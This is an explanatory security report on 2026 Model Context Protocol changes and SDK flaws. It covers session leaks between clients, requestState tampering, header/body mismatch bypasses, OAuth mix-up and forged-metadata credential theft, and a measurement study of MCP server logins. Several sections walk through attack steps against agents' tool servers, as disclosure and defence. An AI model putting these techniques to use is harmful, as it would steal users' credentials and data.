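Sharing is still unsafe in version 1.26.0, but the program now stops with an error when it tries to reuse either object in an unsafe way, so an upgrade can break a server that seemed to work. An error is much better than a silent leak, but it helps only those who upgrade. The library mcp-handler accepted the older SDK versions until its own version 1.1.0. On 1 April, GitLab's *mcp-handler has a tool response leak across concurrent client sessions* (2026) warned that the library's users could leak login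 information as well as tool results.

### One request, before and after

Under the November 2025 version, a client that wanted to search Ana's documents first had to introduce itself. It sent an `initialize` message with its protocol version, name and optional features. The server replied with the same kind of information and, if it used sessions, a session ID. The client confirmed with an `initialized` message, and only then could it call the tool (some headers omitted):

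```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN-M
Mcp-Session-Id: 7f3c-91be

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"search_files",
           "arguments":{"query":"budget"}}}
```

Under the July 2026 version, the client can send the call straight away:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN-M
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_files

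{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":0,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"search_files",
           "arguments":{"query":"budget"},
           "_meta":{
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28",
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
      {"name":"ana-assistant","version":"1.0"},
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{}}}}
```

Every request now carries the information from the handshake in its `_meta` field. If the server doesn't support the client's version, it returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the client tries again. The Model Context Protocol changelog also records the removal of the separate stream that the Ruby attacker took over and of the feature for resuming a broken stream. After a lost connection, the client resends its request under a new number.

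A server can still keep state between calls by giving the model a handle, an identifier such as `draft_41` for an unfinished document, which the model includes in later calls. The protocol has no special type for handles, so the SDK treats them as ordinary text in tool results and inputs.

### Scaling and security

The maintainers said they redesigned the protocol to help it scale. A large service runs on many machines, and a load balancer distributes requests among them. If one machine holds Ana's session, the load balancer has to keep sending her requests to that machine, and the session is lost if the machine fails. SEP-2575, the proposal to remove the handshake, is almost entirely about such problems. Its short security section requires servers to authenticate and authorize each request independently, and states that the proposal raises no other security concerns.

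SEP-2575 originally included new commands for creating and deleting sessions, but the core maintainers then chose to remove sessions instead. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives further reasons for removing them. Nobody had settled what a session was. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one until the user quit. A developer who stored a shopping cart in a session could not know whether the cart would vanish before the next call or appear in every conversation. Sessions also forced clients to fetch the list of tools repeatedly, because the list might differ between sessions.

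This confusion was a security problem. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, if a server's developer misunderstood what a session meant, the server could let two conversations share state, and instructions from one could then influence the other.

Alexander does cite the Python flaw, but does so to defend handles. Handles end up in chat logs and in prompts for other agents, where session IDs seldom appeared. Alexander argues that this exposure isn't a new class of danger, because a leaked session ID already gave access to someone else's session. The maintainers had also published their plan for a stateless protocol in December 2025, before any of the six advisories. No link between the session flaws and the removal of sessions has therefore been shown, even though Alexander knew about one of the flaws.

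An automated survey in the proposal suggests that few developers needed sessions. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% never referred to the session ID in their own code, and 2.5% used it to store application data. The Ruby flaw was in the SDK's own handling of streams, so it could expose a server to hijacking even if the server's own code never referred to the session ID.

Whatever the motive, removing sessions improves security, because a client and server that use only the July version have no session ID to steal. Connections that use earlier protocol versions can still have one, since the official SDKs keep their session code for those versions. The project's twelve-month deprecation period does not apply, because Alexander proposed removing sessions outright. Servers that depend on sessions can stay on an older version until their developers have rewritten them.

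Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July version moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers, which is only half right for sessions. The old protocol enforced little, as the count in the Ruby advisory shows. But the Python maintainers could add the missing check to servers that used their SDK's built-in token login by changing how the SDK looked up sessions. Only developers with their own login code had to write an equivalent check. No SDK release can add the check for handles, because the SDK cannot distinguish a handle from any other text, so every developer has to write it.

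Alexander's advice to developers, none of which is binding, is to compare the handle with the user's login on every call. Then Ben gains nothing by guessing that `draft_42` exists. A server without a login can't make that comparison, so its handles should contain at least 128 bits of randomness and expire.

### The same leak in a new package

On 20 October 2026 the project published five advisories for the TypeScript SDK, which the German site KIberblick explains in *MCP-SDK* (2026). Two concern keeping clients separate, and the others deal with token checks, memory and redirects. CVE-2026-111770 is the February leak again, this time in version 2 of the SDK, which has separate packages for servers and clients. In versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0, the server package could send an answer meant for one client to another.

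The July rules removed sessions, but two clients' answers can still get mixed up if a developer shares one transport object between them. A client must not reuse the number of a request that is still waiting for an answer, but two different clients can both use 0.

The February guards protect the old package from version 1.26.0 on, but the new one lacked them until 2.3.0. The official instructions for using the new package with four popular web frameworks also showed the unsafe pattern of creating the objects once at startup. Developers who copied the example probably copied the flaw too. The maintainers had described this danger eight and a half months earlier.

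Version 2.3.0 blocks sharing of the objects, so a server that shares them stops working properly until its developer changes the code. The simplest fix is to create a new server object and transport object for each request, as in the corrected instructions. This also stops the leak in older 2.x versions. KIberblick lists creating a new pair for each session as another option, which shows that version 2 of the SDK still supports sessions for older connections.

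The other October flaw, CVE-2026-111767, involves tasks, an experimental feature of the November 2025 version for long-running jobs. The server gives the client a task identifier, which the client later uses to request the result. Versions 1.24.0 to 1.31.0 of the TypeScript SDK did not tie tasks to the session that created them. The flaw affected only servers that used the experimental `taskStore` setting, and version 1.32.0 fixes it without changes to their code.

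The Python maintainers had published an advisory for a similar flaw, CVE-2026-52870, on 15 July. According to OSV's *Experimental task handlers* (2026), any connected client could list other clients' tasks, read their results or cancel them. Because attackers could list the tasks, they didn't have to steal an identifier, which helps explain the higher severity of 7.6. OSV records that the fixed version replies "task not found" when a client asks for a task from another session. TypeScript users waited another 97 days for their advisory, despite the project's policy of checking all official SDKs when one has a flaw.

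| Flaw | SDK | Advisory published | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25536 | TypeScript 1.x | 4 February 2026 | Answers went to the wrong client | 1.26.0 |
| CVE-2026-33946 | Ruby | 27 March 2026 | A stolen session ID captured the victim's stream | 0.9.2 |
| CVE-2026-52870 | Python | 15 July 2026 | Clients could read and cancel others' tasks | 1.27.2 |
| CVE-2026-52869 | Python | 16 July 2026 | A stolen session ID worked with any user's token | 1.27.2 |
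| CVE-2026-111770 | TypeScript 2.x | 20 October 2026 | Answers went to the wrong client | 2.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-111767 | TypeScript 1.x | 20 October 2026 | Tasks had no tie to a session | 1.32.0 |

The changes to tasks also show that sessions had a protective use. The July version moved tasks into an optional extension and dropped the command for listing them. In the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, the maintainers explained that without sessions they had no safe way to limit the list to one client's tasks.

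### Akamai's warnings

Akamai published its analysis of the coming July version on 25 June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026). In *The New MCP Specification*, Akamai researchers Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri credit that version with eliminating session hijacking, then list new risks that developers must handle themselves. They are too generous in counting mandatory PKCE among the improvements, because MCP's login rules had required it since March 2025. Akamai sells protection for MCP traffic, so it has a commercial interest in the new risks.

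Four of the warnings are fairly simple:

| Risk | How an attack or mistake could happen | What the July design provides |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned metadata | A client writes `"authenticated": true` in `_meta`, and the server believes it | Servers must authenticate and authorize every request independently |
| Inputs copied into headers | A developer marks an API key for copying, and it ends up in proxy logs | The developer chooses which inputs to copy |
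| Scripts in MCP Apps, the interactive panels that servers can supply | A stored script displays a fake login form | Hosts run panels in a sandbox, and actions started there need the same consent as tool calls |
| Abandoned tasks | An attacker starts an expensive job and disconnects | The server decides whether a call becomes a task |

The warning about state held by clients applies, for example, when Ana asks her assistant to delete three drafts and Docs MCP requires her confirmation. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that before July, the original call stayed open while the client responded. Docs MCP could keep the list of drafts in its own memory. Now it ends the call with a question and a string called `requestState`, which contains the list. Ana's client repeats the call with her answer and the same string, and any of the service's machines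 can complete the deletion.

A malicious client can change the string in between. If Docs MCP checked permissions only before asking the question, Ben could start a request to delete his own files, replace their names in the string with the names of Ana's files, and have the server delete hers.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat `requestState` as attacker-controlled input. If the string affects authorization, data access or the server's decisions, the server must protect it against changes and reject any string that fails the check. One suggested method is an HMAC, a code that the server computes from the string and a secret key. Ben doesn't have the key, so he can't produce a matching code for his altered list.

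An HMAC doesn't stop Ben from reusing one of Ana's strings unchanged. The specification therefore says the protected text SHOULD also include the user, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. Someone could still send the same string twice before it expires, so for a one-time action such as redeeming a voucher, the server MUST store its own record of what it has already done.

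Zavodchik and colleagues correctly object that the specification does not set one standard way to protect the string. Its rules are still stricter than those for session IDs were, because protection is now a MUST wherever tampering could do real harm. The server's developer still has to implement that protection, since the TypeScript SDK passes the returned string on unchecked. The sample string in the maintainers' post on the release candidate was a poor guide, because it looks scrambled but is only encoded. Anyone can decode it into a step number and a list of three files, change the list and encode it again. The example in the final specification has a placeholder for a protected string instead.

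Akamai's warning about mismatched headers concerns `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, which repeat information from the body of the request. InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026) explains that gateways, the programs companies put in front of their servers to control traffic, can direct or limit requests by reading these headers alone. The Model Context Protocol release post suggests that gateways can also authorize requests this way.

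Suppose a company's gateway lets interns use `search_files` but not `delete_file`. An intern sends a request with `search_files` in the header and `delete_file` in the body. The gateway reads the header and lets the request through. If the server acts on the body without checking that it matches the header, it deletes the file.

The July specification requires servers to reject such a request and defines a `HeaderMismatch` error for it. So the attack works only against a server that doesn't compare the header with the body, but the gateway can't tell from a request whether the server behind it does. Because the rule is new in the July version, a server that still accepts the older format may not apply it to requests in that format, and an attacker could try sending one with a harmless `Mcp-Method` header added. A gateway can protect itself by making the comparison, but then it has to read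 the body, which the headers were meant to make unnecessary.

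## Login checks added in July 2026 and the SDK flaws disclosed that autumn

Without sessions, a server can only tell who is calling from the access token in each request. The July 2026 version also tightened the login that produces this token. Clients must now check which login service answered them, and the project began to phase out Dynamic Client Registration. That autumn, the maintainers published advisories for four related SDK flaws, one in Python and three in TypeScript. For three of the four, some or all developers who install the fixed release stay exposed until they also set an option.

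### A code sent to the wrong login service

An MCP client may deal with dozens of login services, because each MCP server specifies its own, whereas most traditional web applications use one chosen by their developers. This makes a mix-up attack possible, in which the client sends an authorization code from a legitimate login service to an attacker's.

Suppose Ana already uses Docs MCP, whose authorization server is at `login.example`. She then adds a recipe server. An attacker runs that server and also an authorization server at `login.attacker.example`. The attack, which DeCock (2026) explains in *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate*, works as follows:

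1. The recipe server names `login.attacker.example` as its authorization server. Ana's client starts a login there and opens the page in her browser.
2. The attacker's login service immediately redirects the browser to `login.example`, with a request for access to Docs MCP in the name of Ana's client.
3. Ana sees the genuine login page of a service she knows, and approves.
4. `login.example` sends an authorization code to the client's return address.
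5. The client believes that this code belongs to the login it started in step 1. It sends the code to `login.attacker.example`, together with the PKCE verifier.
6. The attacker exchanges the code at `login.example` for a token that opens Ana's documents.

PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker copies the client's challenge into the redirected request and the client later hands over the matching verifier. The `resource` field doesn't help either, because the attacker's login service can replace the recipe server's address with that of Docs MCP before it redirects the browser.

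The attack works even if the recipe server isn't malicious. *Mix Up Attacks in MCP*, a set of slides by Emily Lauber, describes a server that offers a choice of login services and a user who picks an impostor whose name has the digit 1 in place of the letter i. Lauber, a product manager at Microsoft, led the project's working group on these attacks. OAuth specialists have known about them since 2016, but she considers MCP more exposed because clients often don't know in advance which login services they will meet, and login services often don't know which clients.

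### Comparing issuers

The client could detect the mix-up in step 5 if it could tell which server had sent the code. *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (RFC 9207), by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, added the `iss` field for this purpose. In step 4, `login.example` would send its issuer identifier in this field along with the code. Because the identifier would not match `https://login.attacker.example`, the issuer the client expected, the client would stop before sending the code anywhere.

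On 25 March 2026, Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, proposed adopting this check. Her proposal became SEP-2468 and part of the July version. Before it opens the browser, a client MUST now record the issuer from the authorization server's metadata and store it with the PKCE verifier. When the response arrives, the client follows these rules from the Model Context Protocol specification:

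| Metadata promises `iss` | Response contains `iss` | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continues |

The two identifiers must match character for character, so even an extra slash at the end causes a rejection. The client must not show the user the text of an error message that arrives with the wrong issuer.

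In a mix-up, the client has the attacker's metadata, and the attacker has no reason to promise an `iss` field. If `login.example` sends its issuer anyway, the client compares it with the issuer in that metadata and stops because they don't match. If `login.example` sends no issuer, the client continues and the attacker gets the code.

Authorization servers SHOULD send the field but are not required to. Lauber chose SHOULD over MUST because many servers don't send the field yet, and a client that required it would lock out their users. The login provider WorkOS describes RFC 9207 as still under-deployed four years after its publication. DeCock, who works at Duende, says the company's IdentityServer has supported the field for years and sends it by default. The maintainers expect to change the SHOULD to a MUST in a future version, which they have not specified, and clients would then reject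 responses without an issuer.

The host's developer may also need to update the host's code. After a login, the browser returns to the host, which passes the authorization code on to the SDK. A host written before July 2026 may pass on only the code. As Lauber's proposal notes, such a host can no longer log in wherever the metadata indicates that responses include an issuer, because the SDK finds none and rejects the response. In the attack on Ana, the metadata doesn't indicate this, so the SDK would continue as if `login.example` had not sent the issuer. Upgrading only the SDK can therefore leave an older host open to the mix-up without any visible error. The draft change for the TypeScript SDK, mattzcarey's *feat(client,core): RFC 9207 iss parameter validation on authorization responses (SEP-2468)* (2026), extended the SDK's public login functions so that hosts could pass on the issuer.

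SEP-2468 cites no disclosed flaw, but it probably responds to a public request, issue 1721 in the project's tracker, titled "Make RFC 9207 issuer validation mandatory". Anthropic later closed a researcher's report about stolen login credentials as a duplicate of that issue, so the request came before the report.

### A web address as a client's name

Lauber considered another defence, giving each login service its own return address. A code that arrived at the address reserved for `login.attacker.example` could then have come only from that service. She rejected the idea mainly because of how the project's maintainers now want clients to register.

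A client that uses a Client ID Metadata Document publishes a short description of itself on the web. The address of this document is also its client ID. For Ana's assistant, the document might look like this:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Ana's Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
}
```

When the assistant starts a login, it sends `https://assistant.example/client.json` as its ID. The authorization server fetches the document at that address and checks that the `client_id` inside matches the address exactly. It also checks that the return address in the login request is listed in the document. It then shows Ana the client's name and asks for her approval. Nobody has to create an account for the client first, and only someone who controls `assistant.example` can change the document.

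The document is the same for every login service, and its author can't list a separate return address for services the client hasn't connected to yet. So Lauber's alternative fails here, and the issuer check became more important as the project moved to this method.

Under Dynamic Client Registration, each copy of the assistant requests a separate ID from each authorization server. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog lists the drawbacks. An administrator may find hundreds or thousands of records for the same application. Anyone can send registrations without logging in, and each registration adds an entry to the authorization server's database, so an attacker could flood it. Clients have to store the IDs and any accompanying secrets, and they can't check whether an ID is still valid.

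These are mostly practical problems, and the July changelog cites no disclosure for the deprecation, so a link to any disclosed flaw has not been shown. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest date for removal. Until then, Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends that clients try an ID that a developer has registered by hand first, then a metadata document, and finally Dynamic Client Registration. If none of these is possible, the client should ask the user to enter the details.

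A metadata document shows who runs a website, but not which program is using the ID. A malicious program on Ana's computer could start a login with the assistant's public ID and wait for the code at the same local return address. The authorization server would then show Ana the name of an application she trusts. The Model Context Protocol specification describes this weakness and says that authorization servers MUST display the host name of the return address and SHOULD add a warning if a client uses only local addresses. But the genuine assistant would trigger the same warning, so Ana would have little reason to take it seriously.

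Metadata documents also expose authorization servers to server-side request forgery, because an unknown client can now choose a URL for the server to fetch. They don't remove the confused deputy problem either, since an attacker can publish a document listing their own redirect URI instead of registering a client with a proxy. The specification still requires proxies to obtain consent for each "dynamically registered client", but users need the same protection when an unknown client uses a metadata document.

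### Credentials that belong to one issuer

SEP-2352 covers clients that still have registered credentials. Suppose Ana's assistant has registered with `login.example` and stored a client secret, a kind of password for the application. An attacker then breaks into Docs MCP and edits its metadata to name `login.attacker.example` instead. A client that looks up its credentials by MCP server would find the ones for Docs MCP and send the secret to the attacker.

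The July rules require clients to store such credentials under the issuer that provided them, not just under the MCP server's address. If the server names a different issuer, the client MUST NOT reuse the old credentials and MUST register again. A client with manually configured credentials can't register again automatically, so it SHOULD show an error. DeCock compares the rule to the advice against reusing passwords. A client that identifies itself with a metadata document doesn't need to register again, since its ID is the same everywhere and contains no secret.

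The maintainers explained the rule with a harmless example: a company moves its MCP server from one authorization server to another. They cite no disclosure for the rule, and the Model Context Protocol changelog lists it as a clarification. A smaller change, SEP-837, requires clients that use Dynamic Client Registration to specify whether they are web or native applications. According to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, authorization servers often treated desktop programs as websites and rejected their local return addresses.

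### The Python SDK and forged login details

The issuer rules work only if the client has the right issuer to compare with. On 7 September 2026, the Python SDK's maintainers released versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, which check this more strictly. They published the advisory, GHSA-qx49-fqc8-xw99, later that month. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), a malicious MCP server could make earlier versions send it a client's credentials for a real login service. The flaw had no CVE number on 29 September.

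A malicious server could do this in two ways. It could name the attacker's own login service. Or it could supply forged login details that named the real service but gave the attacker's address for the token exchange. In both cases, the client sent the attacker three things:

- the authorization code;
- the PKCE verifier;
- the client secret, which keeps working until someone changes it.

PKCE didn't help, because the client sent the attacker the verifier along with the code, so the attacker could pass the check at the real login service. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, demonstrated the whole exchange in a test and obtained a token with all the application's permissions. The user would have seen only the genuine login page.

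Comparing issuers is not enough when the metadata is forged. Ana logs in at `login.example`, which sends its own issuer. The forged metadata names the same issuer, so the two match, and the client sends the code to the attacker's address. To prevent this, the client must first check the metadata. RFC 8414, an older OAuth standard, already required the issuer in the metadata to match the one the client used to look it up. SEP-2468 relies on that check, and the July specification warns that a recorded issuer from an unvalidated source gives no protection.

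Three days after the July release, a comparison by the software company Zuplo showed how easy this difference is to miss. In the table in Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* (2026), that SDK is the only client with a "yes" for issuer validation. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* (2026) reports no issuer validation in the earlier version. Both versions turned out to have the flaw, which affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1.

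The danger was greater for programs that run without a user, such as a nightly job that fetches reports through Docs MCP. The SDK's two login components for such programs don't require anyone's approval, so an attack can succeed as soon as the client connects to a malicious server. The advisory rates the severity at 7.5 for these components, compared with 6.5 where a person must log in. Servers built with the SDK were not affected, nor were clients that used only stdio or supplied their own tokens.

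In the fixed versions, the client determines which login service it expects before it fetches any details, and refuses details that name another. Developers should delete stored client registrations once after upgrading, because the old entries don't record which login service issued them. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, the client's owner should change its secret and revoke its tokens.

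Belt's *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* described the attack before Cycode did, and before the July version came out. Anthropic confirmed that the attack worked but closed the report as a duplicate of issue 1721, and no fix existed at the time. Belt identified the missing check on the metadata's issuer and proposed adding it. A further proposal would have required all of a login service's addresses to be on the same origin as its issuer. That would have broken some legitimate services, such as Google's, which uses different domains for its login page and its token exchange.

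The link between Cycode's report and the Python fix is documented, but the maintainers could have made the same repair months earlier using Belt's article. Anthropic treated Cycode's report as a request for the `iss` rule, but that change to the specification did not fix the flaw, which was in the SDK.

### Three TypeScript flaws

Besides the mixed-up answers and unprotected tasks, the TypeScript advisories of 20 October covered three more flaws, which KIberblick also describes.

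Since June 2025, servers have been required to reject tokens issued for another service, but the SDK did not check a token's audience. The advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-111771, came sixteen months after the rule. If a company's authorization server issued tokens for several services, its MCP server could accept any of them. For example, Token F, which Ana's printing app holds for Files API, would also work on Docs MCP.

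The specification makes the server, not the SDK, responsible for the audience check. The official login tutorial has developers write the check themselves, in the function that verifies tokens, so a developer who followed it was safe. *Atlas survey* (2026), a set of notes on MCP from June 2026, told readers not to skip the check because the SDK's middleware would not do it for them. This division of work was therefore public before the maintainers classified it as a medium-severity flaw. They had made a similar decision about DNS rebinding in December 2025, when they accepted that leaving developers to add a protection by hand was a defect in the SDK.

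CVE-2026-111769 affected the TypeScript client. When a server redirected it to another domain, the client sent its custom headers there, including API keys and session IDs. If the redirect used status code 307 or 308, which tell a client to repeat its request unchanged, it also sent the request body. During a login, the body can contain the client secret and a refresh token, which a client uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again.

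Developers only have to upgrade to fix this flaw, because the updated client follows a redirect only if it stays on the same origin. Anyone who can't rule out an earlier redirect to an untrusted server should also replace any keys the client may have sent. The Python SDK had the same defect, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* (2026).

CVE-2026-111768 let an attacker crash a server without credentials. Before a tool runs, the SDK checks that its input matches the tool's schema. The SDK limited requests to 4 MiB by default, but it didn't limit the number of list elements and object keys it would check. A 4 MiB request can hold about two million one-digit numbers, and checking that many could use up the server's memory. Tools that accept lists were most at risk. The project had already fixed other flaws that could exhaust a server, including CVE-2026-67432 in the Ruby SDK.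 SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52869* attributes that flaw to a request body without a size limit.

### Fixes that wait for a setting

Three of these four advisories describe repairs that leave some or all users exposed after an ordinary upgrade.

| Flaw | Setting the developer must add | What can still happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| GHSA-qx49-fqc8-xw99 (Python 1.30.0 and 2.2.0) | `issuer=`, for programs that log in without a user | The client sends its credentials to whichever login service the MCP server names |
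| CVE-2026-111771 (TypeScript 1.32.0 and 2.3.0) | `expectedResource`, plus a change to the function that verifies tokens | The server accepts tokens issued for other services |
| CVE-2026-111768 (TypeScript 1.32.0 and 2.3.0) | `maxToolInputElements` | One large request can exhaust the server's memory |

According to the Python advisory, for the two components that log in without a user, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". Version 1.30.0 produces a warning, but Python hides warnings of that type by default. An older component for the same purpose has no `issuer=` option, so its users have to switch to a different one.

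The maintainers had a good reason not to make `issuer=` compulsory at once. When a user logs in through a browser, the client has usually registered with the authorization server, so the SDK can record which issuer gave it the credentials. A nightly job gets its secret from a settings file, and the SDK can't tell from the secret who issued it. The SDK could trust the MCP server to identify the issuer, which is the flaw, or refuse to log in, which would stop every existing job on upgrade. Stopping jobs would be especially unwelcome on the 1.x line, which the maintainers keep for developers who are not ready for version 2. Model Context Protocol's *Migration Guide* says the 1.x line still receives critical fixes and security patches.

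The audience check raises a similar difficulty, because only the developer's own function can find a token's audience. Login services use different kinds of tokens, and some are random strings that only the service can interpret. The function now has to report the audience to the SDK, and the developer has to state which audience the server expects. According to KIberblick, if the developer states the expected audience but the function doesn't report one, the server answers every request with a 401 code. If the maintainers had switched the check on for everyone, every server whose function didn't yet report an audience would have failed the same way. Developers who can't upgrade yet can reject tokens for other services inside their own function, which fixes the flaw on any version.

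Compatibility is a weaker argument for leaving the memory limit off. Any fixed limit could break a tool that legitimately accepts very long lists, and the SDK's maintainers can't know how long those lists need to be. But a generous default would affect few tools, and their developers could raise it. With the limit off by default, developers who never read the advisory are left with a server that a stranger can crash. Those who do read it have to set the limit just above the longest input their tools need, and preferably lower the limit on request size too.

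Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials* page states that leaving out `issuer=` is deprecated in the Python SDK and that version 3.0 will require it. This is a reasonable compromise because it gives developers time to find the correct value and ends with a safe default, though it would work better if the warning were visible. Until 3.0, the nightly job can comply with the July rule on binding credentials only if its developer sets `issuer=`, even though the SDK supports the July version of the specification.

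### Stolen tokens and proof of possession

Even if every check works, an attacker can still steal a valid access token from a log or from the user's computer. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The audience check limits a stolen token to one server, and narrow scopes limit what the thief can do there.

The specification currently tries to limit how long a stolen token is useful. Authorization servers SHOULD issue access tokens that expire quickly. For clients that can't keep a secret, such as desktop programs, they MUST replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. Clients and servers MUST store tokens securely. These rules don't help much against someone who can read new tokens as they arrive. In April 2026 the security company Mitiga reported a way to steal the OAuth tokens that Claude Code uses for MCP servers. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied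 two days later that the report was out of scope because the user had already consented to what might happen.

The maintainers now plan to adopt DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an existing OAuth standard that ties a token to a cryptographic key. For Ana, it would work like this:

1. Her client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. When it requests a token, it proves that it holds the private key. The authorization server ties the token to the matching public key.
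3. With every request to Docs MCP, the client sends the token and a short signed statement. The statement includes the request's address, the time and a number for one-time use.
4. Docs MCP checks that the signature comes from the key to which the token is tied.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce the signature, and each signed statement is valid only for one request and a short time. Malware on Ana's computer could still use the private key, or steal it if the client stored it badly. Basic DPoP also would not have stopped an attacker from exploiting the Python flaw, because the attacker got the code and the credentials before any token existed and could have requested a token tied to their own key.

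DPoP also needs support from clients, MCP servers and authorization servers, and the project doesn't control any of the authorization servers. The slow spread of the `resource` and `iss` fields suggests that adoption will take years. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 22 August lists widespread adoption as a goal alongside finishing the specification.

The same roadmap deals with programs that act when no user is present. MCP's login assumes a person with a browser, but many callers are now agents running in the cloud, some of which start further agents. According to the maintainers, existing servers get around this with pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens, which are especially valuable to a thief. The roadmap names three methods to replace them:

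| Method | How it could help |
|---|---|
| Workload Identity Federation (SEP-1933) | A cloud provider vouches for the program, so nobody has to store a secret for it |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) | A company's own login service vouches for the employee, without a separate approval for each MCP server |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | An agent swaps its token for one with fewer permissions and gives that to a helper agent |

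With workload identity, the nightly job would have no permanent client secret to steal, but a malicious server could request its temporary proof of identity instead. The job would therefore still need to be configured with a trusted login service. One of the two components in the Python SDK's September advisory already supports such proofs, and it needs the `issuer=` option too.

The working group meant to develop these methods was still forming in August. The maintainers describe the roadmap as their current thinking, not a firm commitment, and may postpone any of it.

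## How far deployed servers follow the rules

MCP's login rules help only on servers that have a login, and many MCP servers on the internet have none. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the servers without a login and tested the logins of some of the others.

The researchers used the search engines Shodan and FOFA to look for traces of MCP, such as the session header. After removing repeated addresses, they had 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the first message of an MCP handshake and kept the 7,973 that answered as an MCP server would. They checked a random sample of 100 of these by hand, and one was not an MCP server.

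Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any login. Another 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or an API key.

These figures count network addresses, so an operator that runs the same server at many addresses is counted many times. The method may also have missed some well-protected servers. FOFA and Shodan find few servers behind company firewalls, and a server that rejects every message before login may not send the reply the researchers were looking for.

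### Nine checks on 119 logins

To test logins without arranging each one by hand, the researchers needed servers that let a client register itself. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, 1,118 advertised this feature, called Dynamic Client Registration. The researchers removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to need no login, 573 that they could not test and 7 that completed the login without any action by the user. This left 119 servers, or 5% of those with OAuth. More than half of the untestable servers were behind a company's access controls.

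The researchers logged in to each server from Visual Studio Code and recorded the traffic. Their software then repeated parts of the login with changes, such as a different return address or an already used code. They confirmed each result by hand, used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's.

| What the server got wrong | Servers | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Let anyone register a client with any return address | 114 | 95.8% |
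| Accepted a login without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 | 68.1% |
| Did not show the user where the authorization code would go | 72 | 60.5% |
| Accepted return addresses that differed from the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
| Accepted client IDs that nobody had registered | 12 | 10.1% |
| Required PKCE from the MCP client but did not use it with the outside login service | 12 | 10.1% |
| Trusted a return address that an attacker could edit inside `state` | 7 | 5.9% |
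| Accepted the same authorization code twice | 6 | 5.0% |
| Used a missing or predictable `state` value | 3 | 2.5% |

The rows add up to 335, although Zhou and colleagues give a total of 325 and do not explain the difference.

All 119 servers had at least one flaw, but this result depends partly on counting open registration as a flaw. Dynamic Client Registration is meant to let unknown clients register, and a web-based assistant needs a return address on the internet. Zhou and colleagues recommend a list of permitted addresses, which would block an attacker's website but also any honest client the operator had not anticipated. Excluding the registration flaws, at least 102 of the 119 servers still had a problem with PKCE or the consent page.

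The PKCE result is more worrying. MCP requires clients to use PKCE, but in these attacks the attacker writes the login link and can leave out the challenge. If the authorization server accepts that link, anyone who gets the authorization code can exchange it without a verifier. Only the authorization server can prevent this, and Zhou and colleagues want the specification to say explicitly that it MUST reject links without a challenge.

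One server, which let AI tools edit a user's documents, accepted a changed return address and did not require PKCE at login, so an attacker could take over an account by getting its owner to approve a prepared link. Another server, for managing databases, stored a return address inside the `state` value without protecting it, so an attacker could decode the value, insert their own address and encode it again.

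The researchers reported the flaws with practical impact to the vendors and received nine CVE numbers. Seven of them, CVE-2026-26384 to CVE-2026-26390, concern open registration. The project deprecated Dynamic Client Registration in July 2026, but no known evidence links that decision to these reports.

The 119 servers are not a fair sample of all MCP logins because the researchers selected only servers that allow open registration. The registration figures therefore do not apply to servers whose operators register clients by hand. The nine checks also left out the June 2025 audience requirement, so the study does not show how many servers accept tokens meant for another service. Flaws are common in ordinary login services too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed and 43% of those that supported PKCE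 let an attacker bypass it.

### When an open server is a flaw

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One let anyone who connected search a company's internal customer database, which held more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses. This exposure received the identifier CVE-2025-61510.

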